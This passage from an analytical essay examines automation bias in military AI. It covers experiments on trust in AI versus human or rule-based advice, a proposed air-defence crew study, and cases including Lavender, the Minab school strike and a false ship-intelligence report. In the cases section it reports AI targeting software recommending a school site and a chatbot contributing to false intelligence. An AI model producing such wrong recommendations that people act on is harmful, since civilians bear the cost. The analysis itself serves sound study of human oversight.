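Wickens's favourable count and Romeo and Conti's pessimistic review partly concern different kinds of display. Some displays give operators what they need to check an answer, such as the raw data or a calculation to compare with it. Others give reasons for the answer that operators have to take on trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly distinguishes encouraging people to consider the evidence for themselves from helping them understand the AI and its reliability.

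| Experiment | What the fuller display added | Kind of display | Wrong advice accepted, plainer to fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 90% reliable aid | Hazards counted, beside a map of the hazards | Checking | 33% to 35% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | The same, plus scores | Checking | 28% to 27% |
| Patton and colleagues | A sentence justifying the choice | Arguing | 68% to 74%, not significant |
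| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | A confidence score | Neither | 51% to 61%, not significant |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate assessments and written explanations | Mostly arguing | Increased |

The pattern fits the distinction, but it is only suggestive because the tasks and aids differed so much. Checking displays did not make wrong advice more convincing, but people still accepted about as much of it as before.

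A checking display works only if the operator uses it, and several studies in Romeo and Conti's review suggest what makes people do so. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people commit to their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Participants liked these designs less than ordinary explanations. Kupfer and colleagues found that people choosing job candidates made more accurate decisions when they checked the AI's recommendations thoroughly, and that they checked less when the dashboard reduced everything to a single score. Dikmen and Burns found that non-experts given relevant knowledge about lending relied less on an AI's wrong loan predictions.

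Reliance also depends on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Mazes suit this kind of help because a person can follow a drawn route in seconds, even though finding one may take minutes. An explanation is harder to use when a network identifies a blurred vehicle as a T-72. A heatmap over the turret shows which part of the image the network relied on, but the operator still has to know what a T-72's turret looks like and be able to make it out.

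A crew using a learned classifier can therefore have more to go on than the classifier's past performance. The console can show the picture or the track's speed, altitude and IFF reply beside the label, just as it could with a rule-based system. But the crew loses the list of evidence used to produce the label, such as the missing IFF reply in the Tornado case. Without that list, the operator may be unable to tell whether the data on the screen are independent evidence or were already used to produce the label.

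## Experiments that compare AI advice with other advice

Nobody appears to have directly tested the argument that learned classifiers will cause more automation bias than rule-based systems. The closest experiments give people identical advice and change only its stated source. Other researchers have compared how people, including soldiers and pilots, respond to an AI and to a human adviser.

### The same advice under different names

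Psychologists in Berlin ran three such experiments online between November 2020 and April 2021. Volunteers decided whether to grant loans, or estimated how much of a simulated X-ray showed possibly malignant tissue or how much of a chemical container's contents was reactive. Before each judgment they saw a recommendation. The researchers told some volunteers that it came from an AI, an innovative technology that used deep neural networks and learned parameters. They told others that it came from a well-established decision support system with predefined parameters and a fixed algorithm, a description that would roughly fit Patriot's identification software, and the rest that it came from an experienced colleague. They told everyone that the source was more than 90 percent reliable, and the recommendations were the same whatever the label.

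After ten decisions, participants rated their trust in the source from 0 to 100.

| Task | AI | Conventional system | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 76.4 | 78.3 | 84.7 |
| X-rays | 65.7 | 69.6 | 82.6 |
| Chemical containers | 66.8 | 67.1 | 78.8 |

Participants trusted the human significantly more than either machine in all three experiments, and the small differences between the two machines could easily be due to chance. The experiments might still have missed a real difference. A rough estimate from the published averages and test statistics, combining all three experiments, gives a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from the AI scoring about 5 points below the conventional system to about 1 point above it. This is fairly good evidence that calling a system "AI" does not by itself make people trust it much more.

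The researchers expected the perfect automation schema to be stronger for AI than for ordinary software, but found no sign of it for either. They suggest that people may see both as black boxes. If so, the opacity of learned classifiers may matter less to users than to engineers, as the Tornado case also suggested.

These ratings measure trust rather than reliance. In the loan experiment, people said they trusted the human more, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how far their decisions departed from the recommendations.

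The experiments came close to measuring automation bias. Half the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation, such as a full loan for an applicant with no job and large debts. The researchers then excluded the 77 people who followed it exactly, about 17 percent of those who saw it, because they could not tell overtrust from inattention. That was reasonable in a study of trust, but those 77 people are the most relevant to automation bias. The raw data are public, so someone could check whether more of them saw advice labeled as AI than advice labeled as conventional.

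These experiments leave out most of the differences between a learned classifier and written rules. The researchers varied whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI or conventional software, but they kept the pattern of errors the same, and neither source gave reasons. The experiments therefore test whether people start with different expectations of the two, but not what happens after someone has used each for months.

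### Advice from an AI or a person

Comparing an AI with a human adviser can show whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it reveals less about rule-based software. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues had 295 people judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face appeared beside a prediction that supposedly came from an AI or from people, and half of the predictions were wrong.

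Participants gave the same answer as the wrong prediction for 17.9 of 40 faces (about 45 percent) when it came from the AI, and for 16.7 when it came from people. In an earlier study, people without any advice misjudged about 33 percent of faces. At that rate, participants would have matched the wrong prediction on about 13 of the 40 faces without seeing it, so the AI's advice may account for only four or five of the errors.

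The average gap between the AI-advice and human-advice groups was about one face in 40, and the published standard errors put the true gap between zero and three. But within the AI-advice group, participants with a more favourable attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Pearson and colleagues found no such relationship in the human-advice group.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them either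 that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that testing was still under way. The researchers also decided at random whether the advice would be right.

The best-known result is that people with a middling background in AI changed their answers most often after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

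The curve alone cannot establish that, because it counts every change of answer, whether the change corrected a mistake or created one. People with the most background also changed their answers less often than novices did (16 percent compared with 20 percent), so if the novices' rate is a sign of aversion, theirs could be too. Better support is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. However, there are few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the factual questions about AI correctly.

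The task was also very hard for the general public. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have a good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, so much of the switching may have been sensible given what participants knew.

People did not always prefer the AI. Participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when told that testing was still under way. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained analyst.

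### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Kahn also co-wrote the Georgetown brief on Patriot and Aegis.

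| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Those switches as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of wrong advice followed, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The lower ones are shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The higher ones come from a statistical model that covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

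The AI was wrong in about half the trials, and only those trials show how often people accepted wrong advice. Counting only them roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8 percent (20 of about 258) and 18 percent (143 of about 796), which are close to the model's estimates.

Even the higher figures may understate how readily people gave up a correct answer. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the participant had no reason to switch, and the trial counted as showing no bias. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 percent. These are only rough estimates, because time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than in practice.

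Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This result is far less reliable. The 45 percent is again a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and only about half of those contained correct advice, so it would mean that participants rejected about nine tenths of the AI's correct answers.

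The cadets almost certainly did not reject the AI's advice as often as the measure suggests, because it counts every failure to switch answers as a rejection. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as averse to the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but the measure also includes cadets who simply agreed with the AI. The experiment therefore provides no usable estimate of disuse.

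How well an adviser had been tested influenced the cadets more than whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. They did so 6.5 percent of the time for AI advisers and 6.1 percent for human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Civilians responded about equally to all the advisers. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates for both groups, so the difference between well-tested advisers and those still in testing is more informative than the exact rates.

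Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets adjusted their reliance to a description of the adviser, and would presumably have done the same if the description had been out of date. People could place the same confidence in a classifier that had passed its tests in the desert but was being used in a forest.

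It is unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but they did not vary either. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in everyday use. The cadets were also mostly men, were better at the task and volunteered for a little course credit. The statistical model can adjust for only some of these differences.

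In the model, background in AI did not predict mistakes. This fits poorly with the curve in the larger survey, although a model that tests for a steady rise or fall can miss a curve. The cadets' advantage also depends on a count of only 20 wrong switches. Because every participant made an identification before seeing any advice, the experiment could not produce omission errors. Air-defence operators, by contrast, often see the machine's label first and may never form an independent view.

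### Pilots, officers and targeting staff

Experienced personnel may respond differently from cadets because they know which sources have been reliable in the past. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared 37 French student pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators in a simulated attack on ground targets close to friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone sent images of different places, each presented as the target. Participants had five seconds to choose one. The screen showed each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent.

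| Stated reliability | Students who chose the controller | Operational aircrew who chose the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

(The percentages are average shares of trials.)

Both groups usually followed the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human, although the researchers had predicted that older and more experienced people would favour the AI. The students also tended to prefer the human, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.08). The aircrew may have trusted the controller because they had worked with controllers on real missions but had no experience with the drone, which was fictional.

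The researchers found no preference for the machine over another adviser, and conclude more broadly that automation bias was absent. They had chosen pairs of equally plausible images, so participants had no right answer to find and could not check either source. Choosing between two advisers also differs from checking one. A crew might prefer a human controller's report to a classifier's label and still accept the label without question when no controller is available. Marchand and colleagues propose future experiments comparing basic automation with AI, which would come closer to the comparison between Patriot's rules and a learned classifier.

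The largest study with military personnel also found a preference for human sources. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Their two experiments included a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

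This finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends, but it does not show how many wrong recommendations they would accept. Suppose an officer approves 70 percent of human recommendations and 60 percent of the AI's, but cannot tell good ones from bad ones in either case. The officer would seem averse to the AI and would still approve 60 percent of its errors. The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous. The detail may have helped participants judge each strike on its merits or persuaded them to approve more strikes, as written explanations did in the used-car experiment. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on when people rely on AI too much and when too little.

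One condition may be whether people can see the evidence for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared, for example carrying a rifle or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated an AI's object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong.

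The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw. That fits the Sandia experiments, in which people could check the aid by eye. Even a correct "rifle" label was also not enough to decide whether to shoot, because the cadets' orders required them to identify hostile intent and they had been warned that civilians in the area carried weapons. An operator looking at a radar track has no comparable view of the aircraft, and a "hostile" label bears much more directly on the decision to fire.

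Studies of senior officers have mostly asked them about AI instead of having them use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe hypothetical systems with randomly varied features and estimate how much each feature affects people's answers. Lushenko varied nine features, including how the military would use the system, what results it would produce and what oversight it would have, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

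The officers said they would trust AI more if it was precise and served a non-lethal purpose, and if humans kept some control and international bodies oversaw it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these answers contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The answers do show that officers do not trust all AI equally. But a survey of attitudes cannot show whether an officer who wants human control over AI in principle would still follow a wrong label after a long shift at a console.

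### The experiment that is missing

None of these researchers gave trained crews a rule-based aid and a learned aid of equal accuracy and let them use the aids long enough to develop habits. The Berlin experiments compared the two types in name only, over ten decisions. The military experiments compared AI with people or with no advice, and the researchers constructed the wrong answers instead of taking them from a working classifier.

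A better test would use several thousand recorded or simulated radar tracks whose true identities are known. Researchers would run a points system like Patriot's and a trained neural network on the same tracks. They would adjust both until each mislabelled, say, 5 percent of the tracks, with the same mix of missed attackers and friendly aircraft labelled hostile. The two aids would still err on different tracks. Air-defence crews would then work through several hundred tracks with one aid or the other, at a realistic pace, with the speed, altitude and IFF data available on the console.

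If the crews accepted more errors from the network than from the rule-based system, the researchers would also need to find out why. They could tell some crews that the network's labels came from written rules, and tell others that the rule-based labels came from a network. They could also show some crews the criteria behind each rule-based label and hide the criteria from others.

If crews accepted more of the network's errors whatever they had heard about it, and even when the rule-based criteria were hidden, that would support the third premise, that the errors of learned classifiers are harder to anticipate. If crews caught more rule-based errors only when they could see the criteria, that would support the fourth premise, about opacity. If only the system's name affected how many errors crews accepted, the cause would be their expectations, and a better briefing might be enough to correct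 them.

Some crews should identify the same tracks without any aid, because the network might err on tracks that people also find difficult, and crews would get many of those wrong anyway. Subtracting the unaided crews' errors from the aided crews' errors, as with the synthetic faces, would show how many mistakes the aid had added.

Partway through, the researchers would change the conditions without telling the crews, such as by introducing unfamiliar aircraft or jamming, so that each aid mislabelled a quarter of the tracks. They could then count how many wrong labels each crew accepted before it started to check more carefully. The experiment should also include a network that was more accurate than the rules from the start. Equal accuracy isolates the effect of the kind of aid, but armed forces are likely to buy a learned classifier because they expect it to be better.

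Such an experiment would have to be large, because good aids make few errors. Let a_1 and a_2 be the acceptance rates for wrong advice from the two aids. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about this many wrong labels from each aid:

n = 7.85 × [a_1(1 − a_1) + a_2(1 − a_2)] / (a_1 − a_2)²

If crews accept 40 percent of wrong labels from one aid and 50 percent from the other, n is about 385. At an error rate of 5 percent, that takes 7,700 tracks for each aid. The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, but some crews are more trusting than others, so 20 decisions by one crew provide less information than single decisions by 20 crews. If each crew sees 400 tracks, and therefore 20 errors, a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same crew multiplies the required number of errors by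 2.9:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The researchers would then need about 56 crews for each aid, before adding any of the variations in briefing or display. They would need fewer if every crew used both aids, half starting with the rules and half with the network, but a bad experience with the first aid might affect how a crew treated the second. Few armies could spare that many air-defence crews for several days, which may be one reason researchers have relied on cadets, online volunteers and short surveys.

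## What recent wars show about reliance on AI targeting

Writers who warn of automation bias in war often cite three recent events: Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza; the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran; and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. An event supports the claim that learned systems worsen the bias only if a learned system was involved, its output was wrong, a person accepted that output despite available evidence against it, and the same person would have checked a rule-based system more carefully. Based on public information, none of the three events clearly meets all four conditions, and the last is the hardest to show.

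### Lavender and the commanders' threshold

Lavender is software that the Israel Defense Forces used in the Gaza war to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) recounts how the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Early reports also said that reviewers had only seconds to decide on each strike, which Kahn and colleagues think was "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 account by Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which were part of Israel's rules of engagement.

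Both explanations predict that reviewers would approve most recommendations. In the first, the cause is automation bias. In the second, commanders knew that some recommendations would be wrong and decided how many errors to tolerate, and reviewers applied that decision. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not change this policy on acceptable harm.

Lowering the score at which a system recommends targets can increase wrong approvals even if reviewers trust the system no more than before. In a made-up example, a system recommends everyone who scores above 0.95, which gives 400 people, 8 of them wrongly identified. Commanders want more targets and lower the threshold to 0.80, so the system now recommends 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly identified. If reviewers approve 90 percent of the wrong recommendations in both cases, their wrong approvals rise from about 7 to 90.

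Kahn and colleagues argue that people too readily blame software for human error, except when procedures tell operators to carry out its recommendations without thinking critically. When reviewers are under such an order, their approval is not evidence of whether they trust the software. The same difficulty arises with the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust their system.

Overtrust can also shape command policy. Commanders who choose a threshold because they believe 10 percent of recommendations are wrong may keep it after the true error rate has risen to 25 percent. Observing the reviewers would not reveal this bias, because it is the commanders who hold it.

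The public evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right. Kahn and colleagues discuss the matter in a footnote based on one source, and the "rubber stamp" description does not include how many targets reviewers rejected. The 10 percent figure is Lavender's error rate, not the share of its errors that reviewers approved. It is also unclear whether reviewers would have been more careful with written criteria. If the rules of engagement made anyone who scored above a threshold a permissible target, reviewers could have approved targets from a points system like Patriot's just as quickly.

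### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike. It reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

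The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most of what is known about the American decision comes from anonymous officials. In a July letter, 25 senators demanded the findings and described the reported failures as troubling "if accurate" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

The leaks agree that the error began with outdated target data. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that satellite images later showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command used it to create the coordinates for the strike. An analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but had entered the note in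 a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database, whose automated replacement is years late, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times.

People appear to have produced the wrong label and failed to correct it. Nobody has reported that a classifier labelled the school a barracks, so Maven's limited accuracy at recognising objects has no obvious bearing on the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggested that AI might have prevented it. Reviewers who noticed something odd in the days before a strike could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images,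 but it is unclear whether anyone did. The school also appeared in an ordinary search of Iranian business listings.

Later reports gave the Maven Smart System a larger role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. In October, EconoTimes summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much.

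This is the most direct allegation of automation bias in the three cases, and it comes from people with inside knowledge. But their account includes no figures, and they were judging colleagues' confidence after learning that the target was a school. Hawley's complaint about hindsight in the Patriot inquiry could apply here too.

The accounts from March and October may both be right. Maven could have recommended a site that people had mislabelled years earlier, and officers could have treated the recommendation as new evidence that the label was right. They would then have counted the same evidence twice, as a Patriot crew could with a missing IFF reply.

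It is also unclear how much of the recommendation came from machine learning. The software company Palantir built Maven, which includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. None of these accounts explains whether a learned model or a written rule put the school on the first day's list.

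### The warnings that commanders reportedly ignored

In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", as Reed recounts in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

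If this is true, part of the failure was disuse, because people overrode the software's correct warning that the data were old. They seem to have accepted the output that kept the target list moving and dismissed the warning that would have slowed it down. Pressure to strike quickly would explain that choice, but a general tendency to defer to machines would not.

The sources described alerts in the target-development software, but the public accounts do not establish whether people looking at Maven's recommendations also saw them. The answer could change this reading. If Maven passed on the target without the alert, the recommendation seemed more reliable to its users than the data behind it, and their confidence was partly a result of the display.

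Officers probably would not have checked a rule-based system more. A simple program that sorted the same database by military importance would have used the same label. The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The planners trusted another organisation's data without checking it, and no AI recommendation was involved.

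Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This addresses stale data only if the software can reach the tools where analysts record their doubts. Maven would still have missed the 2019 note if the two databases had remained unconnected. The change also does not stop a commander from bypassing a warning. If it works, officers will see fewer bad recommendations, which could make them less likely to catch the remaining ones.

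### The pace of strikes

American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Maven helped by cutting the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If one person spent half an hour checking each target, a team of 20 would need 25 hours to check 1,000. Central Command had more people than that, but software that produces targets faster can still leave less time to check each one.

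A larger campaign lets more errors through even if reviewers catch the same share of them and trust the software no more than before. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are out of date and reviewers catch half of those. A campaign of 100 strikes would include an average of 0.5 mistaken strikes, while a campaign of 1,000 would include about five. If reviewers caught only a quarter because they were rushed, the larger campaign would include about 7.5.

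Reviewers who run out of time can be hard to distinguish from reviewers who trust the system too much, because both approve things they have not checked. One way to tell them apart is to give them more time, since overworked reviewers should then catch more errors, while overtrusting ones may finish early. In the Minab case, commanders had some control over the time available. The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. There was also an optional process for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. According to Bloomberg's investigation, specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

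The technology may still be part of the problem. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while selecting targets at machine speed, and must redesign that standard. This may be true even if every officer trusts the software exactly as much as its reliability warrants.

### The report on the Chinese ship

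In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year because intelligence indicated it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The intelligence was false. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess information about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources said that military aircraft were already in the air.

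Keating considers this "a textbook example" of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. Without those facts, the label is premature. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, accurately summarised a source that was wrong, or given a hedged answer that the analyst turned into a firm one. Only the first is clearly an error by the AI, and even then it would matter whether the analyst had a cargo manifest or other contrary evidence.

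A chatbot also differs from a target classifier in ways that limit the comparison. A classifier chooses among fixed labels, so engineers can test it on thousands of examples and tell operators how often it errs. The analyst may have asked the chatbot a question that nobody had tested it on. The chatbot would have answered in fluent prose, possibly with reasons, which can make wrong advice more persuasive, as in the used-car experiment.

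The case suggests how an AI's error can spread to people who never used the AI. The commanders who prepared the boarding were relying on an intelligence report, and may not have known that a chatbot had contributed to it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. This is a version of the fourth premise, about opacity, though it concerns where a claim came from rather than how a network reached a label. The mechanism she describes is plausible, but it is expert opinion that the incident does not yet confirm. Somebody found the mistake in time, so at least one check worked.

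### Comparing these cases with Patriot

The 2003 Tornado shootdown gives a rough baseline, although the evidence about it is much better.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Lavender | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Written criteria that were too broad | The system's recommendations, the commanders' threshold, or both | An out-of-date label in a database | An analyst's AI-assisted assessment |
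| Evidence against it | Very little within the crew's reach | Not public | Satellite images, public listings and reported software warnings | Not public |
| Time to check | About a minute | Disputed | Years for the label; a day or two for the last review | Not public |
| Basis of the public account | Summary of an official inquiry | Press reports | UN mission and leaks from an unpublished inquiry | Four anonymous sources |

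More evidence that could have exposed the error was available at Minab than in the Tornado case, so Minab fits the strict definition of automation bias better in that respect. But the difference has little to do with whether a system learned its classifications or followed written rules. A Patriot crew defends itself against something that may arrive within a minute, while planners choose a fixed target like the base at Minab well in advance. Summers calls automated air defence the closest comparison for AI targeting, but notes that air defence works within narrow conditions that people set beforehand.

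Wrong engagements also happen without any automated aid. *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), by former US Army Ranger platoon leader Ramos, recounts how his platoon fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009 and wounded two people on its own side. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all seemed to confirm an enemy there. A commander who accepts several mistaken human reports can look just like one who accepts a classifier's mistaken output.

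The clearest recent example of American forces using a learned classifier to find targets is from February 2024, when they struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that Central Command's chief technology officer publicly credited computer vision with helping to identify them. Iraq's government said the strikes had hit civilian sites, but that does not establish that a classifier mislabelled anything. At Minab, by contrast, an error is well established but a classifier's involvement is not.

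These cases should therefore count for very little in a comparison with rule-based systems. The error at Minab would be only slightly more likely if learned systems deepen automation bias than if they do not, because the false label was already in the database. The cases are stronger evidence that a human approval step can fail to catch errors, which the Patriot accidents had already shown.

The Pentagon's inquiry could make Minab much more informative if it includes Maven's usage records. The records might show how many recommendations officers rejected before the first day's strikes, how long they spent on each, whether they opened recent images of the school, and whether the warnings about old data appeared on their screens. With an independent check of which other recommendations were wrong, investigators could calculate how often officers accepted wrong advice in a real war.

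## Whether confidence scores help operators know when to doubt a classifier

The best reply to the argument about automation bias relies on the confidence score that a learned classifier can attach to each label. Operators who check less because an aid is usually right do little harm if they use their remaining checks on the doubtful cases. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 tracks, and the operator has time to check 100. A random 100 would include about two of the wrong labels. If the 100 lowest scores average 0.85 and are accurate, those tracks would include about 15.

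The Patriot crews of 2003 saw only a symbol. In the made-up points system used earlier, tracks with −51 and −90 points would both appear as hostile. Engineers could have displayed the total, so rule-based systems can also give operators some indication of uncertainty. But a points total does not show how often tracks with that total turn out to be hostile, as a confidence score is supposed to.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), published in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's technical digest, argues that identification software must show its users how uncertain its results are. It lists four sources of uncertainty: imprecise evidence, evidence that belongs to a different object, conflict between sources, and an object whose type is missing from the list of possible identities. A single confidence score is best suited to the first. The IFF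 reading that misled the crew of the Vincennes was probably an example of the second, since it seems to have come from another aircraft, and a classifier given the same reading could have assigned a high score to the wrong answer.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A classifier has good score calibration if, among all the answers it scores at 0.9, about 90 percent are right. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) calls the most widely used one. Engineers sort the answers into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

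ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and conf_m is the average confidence score of all answers in the bin.

Suppose a classifier scores 100 tracks at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.6. In tests, it classifies 90 of the first group and 60 of the second correctly, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. In a new theatre, it classifies only 60 of the first group and 50 of the second correctly. The gaps between score and accuracy are now 0.30 and 0.10, and because each group holds half of the tracks, the ECE is 0.20.

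An operator who believed the scores in the new theatre would give too little weight to contrary evidence. Suppose a track labelled hostile with a score of 0.9 behaves in a way that is four times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. The operator would put the chance of a wrong label at 31 percent and accept the label, but the true chance would be 73 percent.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that scores are useful to an operator. A classifier that gave every track a score of 0.9 and was right 90 percent of the time would have an ECE of 0, but its scores would not help an operator choose which tracks to check. To help with that choice, scores must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

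### Correcting the scores

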